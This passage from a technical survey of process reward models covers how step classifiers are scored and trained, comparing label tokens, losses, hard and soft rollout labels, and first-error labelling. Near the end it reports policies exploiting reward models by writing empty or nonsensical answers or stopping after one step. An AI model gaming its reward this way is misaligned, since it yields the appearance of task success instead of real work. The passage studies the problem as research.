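| = | skip | skip |
| 6 | skip | skip |
| Step marker | 1 | "correct" |
| 6 | skip | skip |
| + | skip | skip |
| 4 | skip | skip |
| = | skip | skip |
| 11 | skip | skip |
| Step marker | 0 | "incorrect" |

In ordinary language-model training, the target at the first marker would be the next token, the 6 that opens the second step. The training code replaces that target with the label. The skipped tokens still affect training, because the hidden state at each marker depends on them and gradients flow back through them.

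Wang and colleagues tested whether the loss should skip the other tokens. They trained a PRM, built on Llama 3.1 8B, to check the notes that language models write from doctor-patient conversations. A step was usually a sentence of the note. They kept the same type of loss and changed only which tokens counted in it. They evaluated the PRM on two tasks, picking the note that physicians preferred out of three and picking an error-free note from among versions with errors.

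| Tokens that count in the loss | Preferred note (%) | Error-free note (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the conversation | 46.2 | 95.0 |
| The note, with its markers and labels | 55.0 | 91.2 |
| Step markers and labels | 48.8 | 90.0 |
| Labels only | 37.5 | 77.5 |

Training on labels alone gave clearly the worst results. Wang and colleagues conclude that the PRM needs to learn to write notes while it learns to judge them, perhaps because their backbone had no earlier training on this task. The third row fits that explanation poorly, since step markers contain almost no information about how to write a note, yet adding them recovered most of the lost points. Each test had 80 cases, so one case changes the score by 1.25 points, and the team picked each version's checkpoint by its result on the preferred-note test. But the 17.5-point gap on error-free notes is 14 cases, which is hard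 to attribute to chance.

Wang and colleagues' training text also differs from the format in the table above, where the label is only a target. It includes the true label after each marker, so the network receives the labels of earlier steps as input while it learns to judge the next one. At test time, placeholders replace those labels. In mathematics, Pala and colleagues and the Qwen team compute the loss only on the labels and get good classifiers, but they started with backbones already trained heavily on mathematics.

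### Scores that land on the wrong token

The program that reads the scores must know exactly where each step ends. Many solutions separate steps with a blank line, which is two newline characters. Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, often merge a full stop and the newlines after it into a single token. When this happens, a search for the token that represents only the two newlines finds steps that end in a formula but misses every step that ends in a full stop.

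In the flamingo solution, the PRM800K classifier gave 0.992 to step 1 and 0.233 to step 2, where the error is. If the program misses the end of step 1, it gets only the last three scores and assigns 0.233 to step 1. ProcessBench would count this as a false alarm, even though the classifier located the error correctly. Label tokens have a similar problem. A plus sign with a space before it is often a different token from one without, so a program that trains on one and reads the other gets meaningless scores.

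A dedicated marker that the tokenizer never merges with other text avoids the search problem, as does tokenizing each step separately and recording where it ends. Either way, the number of scores should equal the number of steps, which is easy to check automatically.

Developers also have to decide where a step ends. In Nath and colleagues' work, a step consists of a thought, the choice of a tool, the tool's input and the tool's output. They trained reward models with different scoring positions and used each one to pick the best of 30 attempts at a task. The pick was right 60.3% of the time when the reward model scored whole steps that included the tool's output, and 55.4% when the output was left out. Scoring each part separately gave 49.5% with the output and 45.7% without it.

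### PathFinder-PRM: error types before correctness

Most step classifiers give one verdict per step. Pala and colleagues argue that this mixes two questions, whether the step contains an error and whether it helps to solve the problem. PathFinder-PRM, which they built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, answers them in order, with two forward passes for each step:

1. The program adds the words "Math" and "Consistency" after the step, each followed by a blank token. At the two blanks the model predicts whether the step is free of mathematical errors, such as bad algebra, and free of contradictions with the problem or earlier steps.
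2. The program writes the two predicted labels into the text and adds "Correctness" with another blank. The probability of the positive label there is the step's score.

The mistake in the flamingo solution would be a consistency error, because it contradicts the story. The blanks stop the answer about mathematics from influencing the answer about consistency, which could happen if the model generated the labels one after the other. This method needs eight forward passes for a four-step solution, while an ordinary classifier needs one. The second pass receives only the more likely label from the first, so if the first pass narrowly picks the wrong label, the second treats it as certain.

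The training labels came partly from PRM800K. Steps that annotators marked positive received three positive labels. Neutral steps were labeled free of errors but not correct, because they do not advance the solution. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model labeled the negative steps, and the team dropped any that it rated entirely right. The team also added about 50,000 solutions from a weaker policy.

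Pala and colleagues compared PathFinder-PRM with a plain version that predicts only correctness and a two-pass version that merges the two error types into one. The search column gives average accuracy on six sets of problems when the PRM picks each next step from eight candidates.

| Version | Training data | ProcessBench F1 | PRMBench | Search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes, two error types | PRM800K | 65.2 | 65.0 | 46.9 |
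| Plain | PRM800K | 64.9 | 64.4 | 45.0 |
| Two passes, two error types | Both sources | 69.5 | 67.7 | 48.3 |
| Two passes, one error type | Both sources | 67.0 | 67.3 | 45.4 |
| Plain | Both sources | 67.6 | 64.9 | 45.5 |

The gain from two passes is small, and with PRM800K alone it nearly vanishes on ProcessBench, where the plain version does better on the two olympiad-level subsets. The search results are weaker evidence for two passes than the 2.8-point advantage with both data sources suggests, because almost all of that advantage comes from three more correct answers out of 30 on one competition and three more out of 40 on another. On the much larger MATH set, the plain version was 2.8 points better.

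### Does the output layer affect accuracy?

No published experiment seems to train step classifiers on identical data and change only the output layer. The closest is in *Generative Verifiers*, which tests scores for whole solutions rather than steps. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained two versions of Google's Gemma models. One applied a sigmoid to the logit of a single special token, and the other predicted "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the answer was correct. The Yes/No version did about as well or slightly better, but it had also trained on writing solutions, which the team found helpful by itself, so the output layer may not explain any of the difference. The large gains came from a version that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

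*ProcVLM* (2026) compares two ways of getting an estimate of a robot's progress on a task from a single trained model, either through a head or as a number in generated text. On familiar tasks, both put moments in the right order about equally well (0.806 for the head and 0.803 for the text). On unfamiliar tasks, the head did better (0.728 against 0.684). This is only weak evidence about step classifiers, because generating a number differs from reading the probability of a label token.

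Pala and colleagues' plain version allows an indirect comparison. It predicts a label token, was trained only on PRM800K and scores 64.9 on ProcessBench. Qwen's PRM800K classifier uses the same backbone with a classification head and scores 56.5. The 8.4-point gap may not be due to the predicted token alone, because the training data also differed. The plain version had about 350,000 training samples to Qwen's 264,000, a second model had filtered its negative labels, and it treated neutral steps as wrong, whereas Qwen treated them as correct.

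Duan and colleagues' results, by contrast, show that a model with a classification head can also score highly. They too started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct but used heads, and reached about 67 after training on 100,000 solutions labelled by a reasoning model. After their method selected more training data from over a million further solutions, the score rose to 75.0, above every version of PathFinder-PRM. Qwen's classifiers all have the same kind of head, yet changing only the training data moved the score by more than 27 points, over three times the gap between Pala and colleagues' plain version and Qwen's classifier.

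## Training losses for step scores

Whatever the output layer, training compares the classifier's score for a step with a label. The loss measures the mismatch as one number, and its gradient, or slope, determines the direction and size of the correction. The gradient is easiest to interpret with respect to the logit *z*, where the score is *p* = σ(*z*). Training moves *z* against the gradient, so a positive gradient lowers the score.

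Most step classifiers use a pointwise loss, which compares each score with its own label and ignores the other steps.

### Cross-entropy and squared error

For a single step with label *y*, the binary cross-entropy given earlier and its gradient are

$$\ell_{\text{BCE}} = -y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{BCE}}}{\partial z} = p-y$$

The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to *p* is (*p* − *y*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)], and the slope of the sigmoid is *p*(1 − *p*). Their product is the gradient with respect to the logit, *p* − *y*, which is the score minus the label. If the classifier gives 0.99 to a wrong step (*y* = 0), the gradient is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1.

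Mean squared error uses the squared distance between score and label:

$$\ell_{\text{MSE}} = (p-y)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{MSE}}}{\partial z} = 2(p-y)\,p(1-p)$$

When squared error is applied to a sigmoid score, the gradient keeps the factor *p*(1 − *p*), which is almost zero when the score is near 0 or 1. A wrong step with a score of 0.99 produces a gradient of about 0.02, fifty times smaller than with cross-entropy. Squared error is therefore very slow to correct a confident score that disagrees with the label, which hurts if the label is right and helps if it is wrong. Some developers apply squared error to the raw output without a sigmoid. The gradient is then 2(output − *y*), which lacks the *p*(1 − *p*) factor, but the output can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

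Cross-entropy and squared error are both minimized by predicting the average label. Suppose the classifier cannot tell a group of steps apart, so it gives them all the same score *p*, and their labels average ȳ. The gradient of the average cross-entropy with respect to the logit is *p* − ȳ, which is zero only at *p* = ȳ. The average squared error is (*p* − ȳ)² plus the variance of the labels, which does not depend on *p*, so it is also smallest at *p* = ȳ. Neither argument requires the labels to be 0 or 1, so both also apply to soft labels.

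With enough data, a classifier learns the average label that the labelling process produces. If people judge each step, the score approaches the chance that an annotator would accept the step. If every step is labelled by whether the final answer is correct, the score approaches the chance of finishing correctly. *FreePRM* (2025) describes a method of the second kind, OVM, which applies squared error to unfinished solutions using only the correctness of the final answer.

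### Three label classes

PRM800K has positive, neutral and negative labels, and a classifier can keep all three. It produces three logits, converts them into probabilities with a softmax, and trains on the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class:

$$\ell_{3} = -\sum_{k} y_k\log p_k, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell_{3}}{\partial z_k} = p_k-y_k$$

where *y*ₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the other two. Take a neutral step to which the classifier gives 0.5 for positive, 0.3 for neutral and 0.2 for negative. The gradients are +0.5, −0.7 and +0.2. If the developer counts neutral as correct, as Lightman and colleagues did, the step's score is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and a two-class loss would give a gradient of only −0.2. Most of the three-class correction goes into separating neutral from positive, which has no effect on that score. In return, the developer can decide after training whether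 a neutral step should pass. Under the stricter rule, the same step would score 0.5.

### Hard and soft rollout labels

The choice between hard and soft labels arises mainly with rollouts. Suppose a program samples eight continuations from a step and six reach the right answer. The soft label is 6/8 = 0.75, while the usual hard label is 1 because at least one continuation succeeded. If the classifier currently gives the step 0.9, training on the soft label lowers that score and training on the hard label raises it.

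| Label | Cross-entropy gradient | Squared-error gradient | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, 0.75 | +0.15 | +0.027 | Falls |
| Hard, 1 | −0.10 | −0.018 | Rises |

Training on the eight continuations separately, with label 1 for each success and 0 for each failure, gives the same average gradient as the soft label: (6 × −0.1 + 2 × 0.9) / 8 = 0.15.

A hard label of this kind estimates a different quantity from a soft label. If the policy's true chance of success from a step is *q*, the soft label averages *q* and the hard label averages 1 − (1 − *q*)⁸, which is 0.34 when *q* is 0.05 and 0.94 when *q* is 0.3. A classifier trained on hard labels thus learns to predict the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, rather than the chance that a single attempt does.

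Zhang and colleagues at Qwen compared hard and soft labels. Their first rollout-trained classifiers scored 40.2 on ProcessBench with either kind, and in best-of-8 the hard-label version averaged 65.5% and the soft-label version 64.4%. They then built a set of 3 million samples, again with eight continuations per step, and found no clear difference between the labels. Next they kept only the 1.5 million samples on which rollouts and a language-model judge agreed about where the error was. On this set hard labels did substantially better on both tests. The team thinks noise had hidden the difference in the earlier comparisons.

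They give two reasons. Whether a step is correct is a fixed fact, so a soft label below 1 on a correct step makes the difference between right and wrong steps less clear. Eight continuations also give only a rough estimate of a step's chance of success. When the true chance is 0.75, the standard error is about 0.15, and about one such step in ten will succeed in all eight continuations.

The team also varied how many of the eight continuations must succeed for a step to count as correct, moving the cutoff from 1/8 to 7/8 on the 3 million samples. Results on both tests got worse as the cutoff rose, so the best rule was to label a step wrong only if all eight continuations failed. On a hard problem, the policy may succeed only 30% of the time from a correct step. A rule that needs four successes then labels that step wrong 81% of the time, while a rule that needs one does so 6% of the time.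 However, the lenient rule also mislabels wrong steps from which the policy sometimes recovers. If the chance of recovery is 10%, it labels 57% of them correct. In Qwen's data, labeling correct steps wrong evidently did more harm than labeling wrong steps correct, but the opposite could be true for a policy that corrects itself more often.

Two things weaken the result as evidence about soft labels. In the training recipe the team describes, hard labels are paired with cross-entropy and soft labels with squared error, so the loss changed along with the label. The filter also favours hard labels. Once the judge has confirmed the location of the error, it has also accepted every surviving step with at least one success, which is consistent with a label of 1 but not with a label of 0.4.

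### The case for soft labels

A soft label keeps information that a hard label discards, since the hard label is 1 for both one success in eight and eight in eight. It is also the right target if the score is meant as a forecast, for instance to help a search program choose which unfinished solution to continue. Cross-entropy accepts fractional targets unchanged. In *Process Reward Modeling with Entropy-Driven Uncertainty*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter model this way, using the success rate as the target for one label token and the remainder as the target for the other. With training solutions to only 7,500 problems, the model reached 71.1% in best-of-8 on MATH, against 71.6% for Qwen's 72-billion-parameter classifier and 57.8% for the policy alone. They did not test a hard-label version or report ProcessBench results, so the comparison gives little evidence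 about how well soft labels teach a classifier to locate errors.

A fractional label can also represent doubt about the original label. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a classifier on hard rollout labels. Wherever its score differs strongly from a label, they replace the label with that score and train again. This raised ProcessBench F1 from 44.3 to 57.4. Only suspect steps get fractional labels, which avoids the problem Qwen raised of marking down good steps.

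Few studies directly compare the two kinds of label under the same loss. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (Zhang et al., 2024) used cross-entropy for both and repeated each run five times. It used each classifier to select the best of 16 solutions per problem, fine-tuned the policy on those solutions and measured the policy's accuracy.

| Policy | Test | Soft labels (%) | Hard labels (%) |
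|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | GSM8K | 78.5 ± 0.3 | 79.0 ± 0.5 |
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | MATH | 30.4 ± 0.8 | 31.5 ± 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | 82.9 ± 0.4 | 82.4 ± 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | MATH | 42.8 ± 0.4 | 43.8 ± 0.8 |

The paper calls hard labels consistently better than soft labels, but soft labels do better in one of its four comparisons. The gaps are also modest, at 0.5 to 1.1 points, or at most 1.4 times the larger standard deviation in each pair. The paper notes that Luo and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion earlier in 2024. The choice between hard and soft labels seems to matter little on unfiltered rollouts.

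### Labels between soft and hard

The main proposal of Zhang, Wang and colleagues is a label that lies between the two. They start from the way developers usually train a policy with rewards, which is to maximize the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original policy π₀:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r\big]-\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy π has moved, and a small η makes the penalty heavy. From this objective they derive the reward that an unfinished solution should get. When a right final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and a share *q* of the continuations written by π₀ succeed, the reward is

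$$r=\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\big(1-q+q\,e^{\eta}\big)$$

As η approaches zero this becomes the soft label, and as η grows without limit it becomes the hard label.

| Successes out of 8 | Soft label | η = 2 | η = 10 | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula also implies that the average of *e*^(η*r*) over the next steps π₀ might write equals its current value. A score therefore rises only after a step that leaves the solver in a better position than the policy's typical next step would, and it falls after a worse one.

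The method's entropy term acts on the labels, and the classifier itself trains with ordinary cross-entropy, although the survey by Zheng and colleagues presents the method as a guard against overconfident predictions. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) instead adds an entropy bonus to the training objective. Its model outputs a probability for each possible position of the first wrong step, and the bonus is there to keep it from settling on one position too early. With the weakest of three bonuses, the model was almost certain of one position by training step 400.

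The gains from the intermediate labels are modest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used their classifier to pick one of 64 solutions that a stronger policy, OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, wrote for each MATH problem. It picked a correct solution 70.4% of the time, compared with 68.3% for soft labels and 68.8% for hard labels. With four solutions per problem, hard labels did about as well as the new method (69.2% and 69.1%). The best η was 1 or 2 for MATH and 15 for GSM8K, so developers have to tune it for each kind of problem, while the two baselines have no such setting. The team did not test how well the classifier locates errors.

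In one experiment, training the model to output a score directly, by regression, did worse than training it to predict a label token on both GSM8K and MATH. The gap was wide on MATH. The regression format also split each solution into separate training examples, one per step, so the difference may not be due to the loss.

### Ranking the steps of a solution

Li and Li's loss answers their objection to pointwise losses by comparing all the steps of a solution at once. Each step has a score *Q* on the logit scale, *C* lists the correct steps in order, and *W* lists the wrong ones:

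$$\mathcal{L}_Q=-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t=0}^{|C|}\log\frac{e^{Q_{c_t}}}{\sum_{q=0}^{t}e^{Q_{c_q}}+\sum_{w\in W}e^{Q_w+\zeta}}$$

Each term compares one correct step with the correct steps before it and all the wrong steps. The loss falls when that step scores higher than the earlier correct steps and far higher than the wrong ones. The entry for *t* = 0 has a fixed score of 0, which represents the problem before any step and serves as a reference point for the other scores.

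The margin ζ controls how far below the correct steps the wrong steps must score. Within one term, the gradient on a wrong step's score is that step's share of the denominator. Suppose one correct step scores 2 and one wrong step scores 0. Without a margin, the wrong step's share is 0.11, so the loss hardly pushes its score down. With ζ = 4, the wrong step's weight in the denominator grows by a factor of *e*⁴, about 55, and its share rises to 0.87.

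The ordering depends on Li and Li's assumption about an ideal policy. They checked it using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a stand-in for that policy, sampling 32 continuations from every step of 256 solutions. Success rates rose along runs of correct steps and were generally above 0.5 there. Later wrong steps generally had lower rates than earlier ones, mostly below 0.15.

The margin matters more than the ordering of correct steps. When the classifier chose among 128 MATH solutions from MetaMath-Mistral-7B, 44.6% of its picks were right with ζ = 4 and 36.4% with no margin, although both versions rank the correct steps. A classifier trained with cross-entropy on slightly more data scored 42.0%. Following their theory, Li and Li also tried ranking the wrong steps among themselves, but accuracy at ζ = 4 fell to 40.2%. They attribute this to the automatic labels in their training set, Math-Shepherd,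 which mark every step after the first error as wrong.

Li and Li emphasize their most favourable comparison, in which their method scored 51.4% on MATH and the cross-entropy classifier scored 39.8%. Both chose among 128 solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which gets 37.4% right with a single attempt, so the classifier was barely better than a random pick. With eight solutions, their method scored 47.6%, the classifier 43.6% and an outcome reward model 45.0%. The 51.4% was also with ζ = 2. With ζ = 4, the better setting for the other two policies on MATH, their method scored 47.8%.

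Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, repeated the comparison as a baseline for their own method. They trained on Math-Shepherd with three backbones and scored the same sets of candidate solutions as Li and Li. Across 18 combinations of backbone, policy and test set, ranking beat cross-entropy in 17, by 2.7 points on average, and squared error beat cross-entropy in 16. But with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath backbone and the Llama-3 policy on MATH, ranking led by only 0.3 points (40.6% against 40.2%, averaged over sample sizes from 8 to 128), whereas Li and Li's figures for nearly the same set-up, averaged the same way, give a lead of 6.1 points. Li and Li's result therefore depends a good deal on training details other than the loss.

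The order reversed on ProcessBench, where cross-entropy averaged 28.7, the ranking loss 23.8 and squared error 21.3 with a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone. Cross-entropy led on every subset except GSM8K.

Part of the reason may be the threshold, since a ranking loss mainly trains the gaps between scores and ProcessBench tests their absolute level. In an example from Li and Li, a seven-step solution makes its first error at step 4. The cross-entropy model's scores fall gradually from 0.92 to 0.40 and drop below 0.5 only at step 6. The ranking model's scores, converted to probabilities, are 0.42, 0.49 and 0.48 for the three correct steps and 0.004 at the error. The drop is at the right step, but flagging the first score below 0.5 would pick step 1.

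### Preferring one next step to another

The pairwise loss that Agrawal and colleagues apply to a right and a wrong next step is

$$\ell_{\text{pair}}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=r^{+}-r^{-},\qquad \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{pair}}}{\partial m}=-\sigma(-m)$$

where *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ are the scores of the right and the wrong step. Only the gap *m* matters, so adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing. Suppose a right step scores 0.85 and a subtly wrong one 0.80. Cross-entropy pushes the wrong step's logit down with a gradient of 0.80, although the order is already correct. Agrawal and colleagues argue that the two steps share much valid reasoning, so such a push can suppress the good reasoning along with the bad and cause false alarms. Their loss only widens the gap.

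The loss makes no assumption about how scores should change along a solution, but the training pairs assume that skipping ahead is wrong. PRM800K yields about 26,000 pairs, and the team made many more by taking a later step from the same solution and treating it as a wrong next step. For example, the root of a quadratic equation is a bad next step if the simplifications before it are missing. This brought the total to about 220,000 pairs without new annotation, but it could teach a classifier to give valid shortcuts low scores.

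The baseline was Qwen's 7-billion-parameter classifier, which accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps on PRMBench. Further training with cross-entropy lowered this to 67.3%, and training with the pairwise loss on the same steps lowered it to 61.8%. The full method, with the extra pairs and a schedule from easy pairs to hard ones, lowered it to 47.1% but raised false alarms from 4.3% to 12.7%.

The two effects nearly cancel on ProcessBench, where average F1 was 73.0 before the training and 72.3 after the last reported round. On OlympiadBench, the classifier located more errors (58.5% of faulty solutions, up from 54.6%) but passed fewer correct solutions (72.6%, down from 85.5%). A small policy trained with the new classifier as its reward scored 42.5% on GSM8K, against 31.2% with Qwen's classifier. It scored 1.6 points higher on MATH and slightly lower on OlympiadBench.

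The schedule discards every pair that the starting classifier ranks in the wrong order, because the team considers such pairs too hard to learn from. As a result, training never uses the classifier's clearest mistakes. The team's proof that pairwise training lowers false accepts assumes that it raises the scores of right steps and lowers those of wrong ones. They support this assumption with a plot of the scores, so the evidence for the claim is empirical.

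*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), a theoretical study of when comparisons help reward learning, describes their benefits as inconsistent. It cites Guan and colleagues (2025), who got better mathematical reasoning from preference pairs than from regression on step values. It also cites experiments on Atari games in which neither approach was reliably better.

### Whether the gains survive clean labels

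The evidence so far suggests that most of the gain disappears when the task is locating errors. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter backbone with three losses. The soft labels came either from rollouts or from their own method, which measures how much a step raises a language model's probability for the right answer compared with wrong ones.

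| Loss | Labels | ProcessBench F1 | PRMBench | Best-of-8 on MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Rollouts | 27.7 | 38.8 | 45.4 |
| Squared error | Rollouts | 31.0 | 43.1 | 45.4 |
| Li and Li's ranking | Rollouts | 37.9 | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| Cross-entropy | Lee and colleagues' | 34.6 | 58.8 | 48.2 |
| Squared error | Lee and colleagues' | 35.5 | 59.9 | 47.2 |
| Li and Li's ranking | Lee and colleagues' | 35.6 | 56.7 | 46.2 |

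With rollout labels, ranking beats cross-entropy by 10.2 points on ProcessBench. With the other labels, ranking leads by only 1.0 point on ProcessBench and trails on the other two tests. On PRMBench, changing the labels under cross-entropy adds 20 points, while changing the loss adds at most 7. *FreePRM* says that classification and ranking both depend heavily on good step labels, but in this experiment ranking was less sensitive to label quality. Ranking's advantage may come largely from its tolerance of bad labels.

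Lee and colleagues' labels are better for training but far from clean, since their best ProcessBench score with these three losses is well below the 56.5 that Qwen's classifier reached with human labels. Neither they, nor Li and Li, nor Zhang, Gao and colleagues trained a ranking loss on human labels. Li and Li's theory suggests that cross-entropy on hard labels has the same target as ranking in the limiting case where the ideal policy never errs after a correct step and never recovers from a wrong one, because every correct step then has a value of 1 and every wrong step a value of 0.

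Agrawal and colleagues tested the pairwise loss on human labels, taking their original pairs from PRM800K. It gave 5.5 points fewer false accepts than cross-entropy, but the full method did not improve F1 on ProcessBench. The pairwise loss is therefore most useful to a developer who needs to rank candidate steps during a search and can tolerate more false alarms. The strongest plain classifier for finding the first error, Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model, uses cross-entropy on hard labels that two methods agreed on.

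## Labelling up to the first error or labelling every step

Every loss in the previous section needs a target for each step it covers, so developers have to decide what to do with the steps after a mistake. Consider a shirt that costs €40. The shop takes 25% off and then adds 10% tax, and a customer pays with a €50 note. The correct change is €17. A policy writes this solution:

1. The discount is 25% of €40, which is €10.
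2. The discounted price is €40 − €10 = €30.
3. The tax is 10% of €40, which is €4.
4. The customer pays €30 + €4 = €34.
5. The change is €50 − €34 = €16.

Step 3 is wrong because the tax applies to the discounted price. Steps 4 and 5 add and subtract correctly, but they start from the wrong tax.

First-error labelling marks steps 1 and 2 as correct and step 3 as wrong, and leaves steps 4 and 5 out of the loss. Prefix labelling marks a step as correct only if it and everything before it are correct, so steps 3, 4 and 5 all count as wrong. Independent step labelling labels each step on its own, so steps 4 and 5 count as correct. The table applies all three rules to one set of scores.

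| Step | Score | First-error label | Prefix label | Independent label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.60 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.70 | none | 0 | 1 |
| Correct / wrong targets | | 2 / 1 | 2 / 3 | 4 / 1 |
| Total cross-entropy | | 0.51 | 2.63 | 1.38 |
| Average per labelled step | | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.28 |

Steps 1 to 3 contribute the same 0.51 to every total, so the totals differ only because of steps 4 and 5. Prefix and independent labels move the scores of those two steps in opposite directions. At step 4, the prefix label gives a gradient of +0.60, which lowers the score, and the independent label gives −0.40, which raises it. First-error labelling gives no gradient there.

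### Stopping at the first error

Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first mistake mainly to make a fair comparison between step labels and outcome labels. Both kinds of label show whether a solution contains a mistake, so step labels that stop at the first one add only its location. Labelling later steps would have given process supervision a larger information advantage. Stopping there also keeps the human work similar for both kinds of label, because where no program can check the final answer, an annotator who wants to reject a solution has to find a mistake in it anyway.

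Duan and colleagues give a different reason, that the correctness of later steps is hard to define. In step 4 of the shirt solution, for example, the sum 30 + 4 = 34 is true, but the claim that the customer pays €34 is false. An annotator will accept the step if they judge only the arithmetic and reject it if they judge the claim about the customer.

Even a rubric that allows for repairs can end up as first-error labelling. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a step classifier for subjects beyond mathematics on data labelled by a language model. Under the labelling instructions, a good step may correct an earlier mistake. But the model returns only the position of the first bad step, and the team discards everything after it, so repairs are never labelled. The resulting dataset has 487,380 step labels, of which 47,163 are negative, one for each faulty solution.

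Labelling only up to the first error discards few steps when solutions are short, but it can discard most of a long solution because first errors tend to come early. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical reasoning, first errors by 14 models were most common at steps 3 to 5. In *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025), a policy that reasons at length averaged 13.1 steps per solution on MATH and 25.8 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. If the first error in a 26-step solution comes at step 4, first-error labelling uses four steps and drops 22.

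### A likelihood for the position of the first error

First-error labelling also has a statistical justification. Let *p*ₜ be the classifier's score at step *t*, read as the probability that the step is correct given that all earlier steps are. For the first error to fall at step *j*, the solution must get through steps 1 to *j* − 1 and then fail. If *J* is the position of the first error, the chain rule of probability gives

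$$P(J=j)=(1-p_j)\prod_{t<j}p_t, \qquad P(\text{no error})=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p_t$$

For the shirt solution, the probability of a first error at step 3 is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.60. The negative logarithm of the first formula is

$$-\log P(J=j)=-\sum_{t<j}\log p_t-\log(1-p_j)$$

This is the cross-entropy on the labels 1, …, 1, 0, and it equals 0.51 here, matching the total in the table. Minimizing the summed cross-entropy on first-error labels is therefore maximum likelihood estimation of the first error's position. Scores after step *j* don't appear in the formula, so a developer who cares only about that position can leave them out without distorting the estimate. Duan and colleagues average the loss over each solution's labelled steps instead of summing it, which gives long solutions less weight than the exact likelihood would.

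The five scores also give a probability for every possible outcome: 5% for a first error at step 1, 9.5% at step 2, 59.9% at step 3, 10.3% at step 4, 4.6% at step 5, and 10.8% for no error. These add up to 100%, apart from rounding.

Statisticians use the same construction to model the time until an event. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to AI agents that can defer or make a claim at each step. The analysis fits a logistic regression with one row per step, labelled 0 while the agent defers and 1 when it first makes a claim, and includes no rows after that. An agent that never makes a claim contributes only zeros, just as a correct solution contributes only "correct" labels.

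Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, derive the likelihood for reasoning steps and present it as a fix for PRMs that judge each step in isolation, including, in their view, Lightman and colleagues' classifier. But one of their loss terms is identical to the cross-entropy above, so a classifier trained on first-error labels already learns probabilities that depend on the earlier steps. They add a second term for solutions with a wrong answer, the negative logarithm of the probability that an error occurs anywhere. This term also affects the steps after the error, but only weakly. In the shirt example, its gradient at step 4 is 0.05, compared with 0.60 for a prefix label.

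They tested the method in best-of-N with two language models and two sets of problems, choosing among 8 to 128 solutions. It averaged about 0.9 points more than a plain PRM they trained on the same Math-Shepherd data. Math-Shepherd's labels follow the prefix rule, so the result is some evidence that first-error training does at least as well as prefix training, but the evidence is weak because the extra term also changed.

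### Finding the first error without labels

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* uses the likelihood to train a step classifier without any labels. The classifier's scores assign a probability to each possible position of the first error, so the method can sample a position from these probabilities, measure how plausible it is, and adjust the classifier to make plausible positions more likely.

The program measures plausibility with an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For each candidate position, it writes out the solution with a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after the step at that position. It then adds the logarithms of the probabilities that the language model gives to those signs. This is the first-error formula with the language model's probabilities in place of *p*ₜ. The shirt solution has six candidates, one for an error at each of its five steps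 and one for no error.

The team puts about 13 solutions into one text so that the language model can use earlier ones, with their signs, as examples. This improved its judgments, but it also allowed the total to be very high when every solution was judged to have its error at step 1, or when none was judged to have an error, whatever the solutions contained. The team added a penalty that takes effect when those two verdicts make up more than about three quarters of a batch.

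The label-free classifier reads each solution separately and averages about 48 on ProcessBench. The same language model averages about 37 if it scores the candidate positions of each solution directly. Qwen's classifier, which was trained on human labels and used a smaller backbone specialized in mathematics, reached 56.5. In best-of-8, the label-free classifier averaged 60.1%, and a classifier with the same design trained on PRM800K's human labels averaged 60.0%. But all ten reward models in the comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so this test hardly separates them.

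The two classifiers differed more as rewards for training a policy. When the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the supervised classifier's scores, training collapsed within 50 iterations. Training with the label-free classifier continued for the whole run, and the policy reached 82.9% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 80.1% when the reward came from checking final answers. With a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter policy, both classifiers eventually failed. The policy learned to write empty or nonsensical responses under the supervised classifier, and to stop after a single sensible step under the label-free one. None of the three labelling rules prevents the policy from stopping early, because a correct first step with nothing after it contains no error.

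### Carrying the error forward

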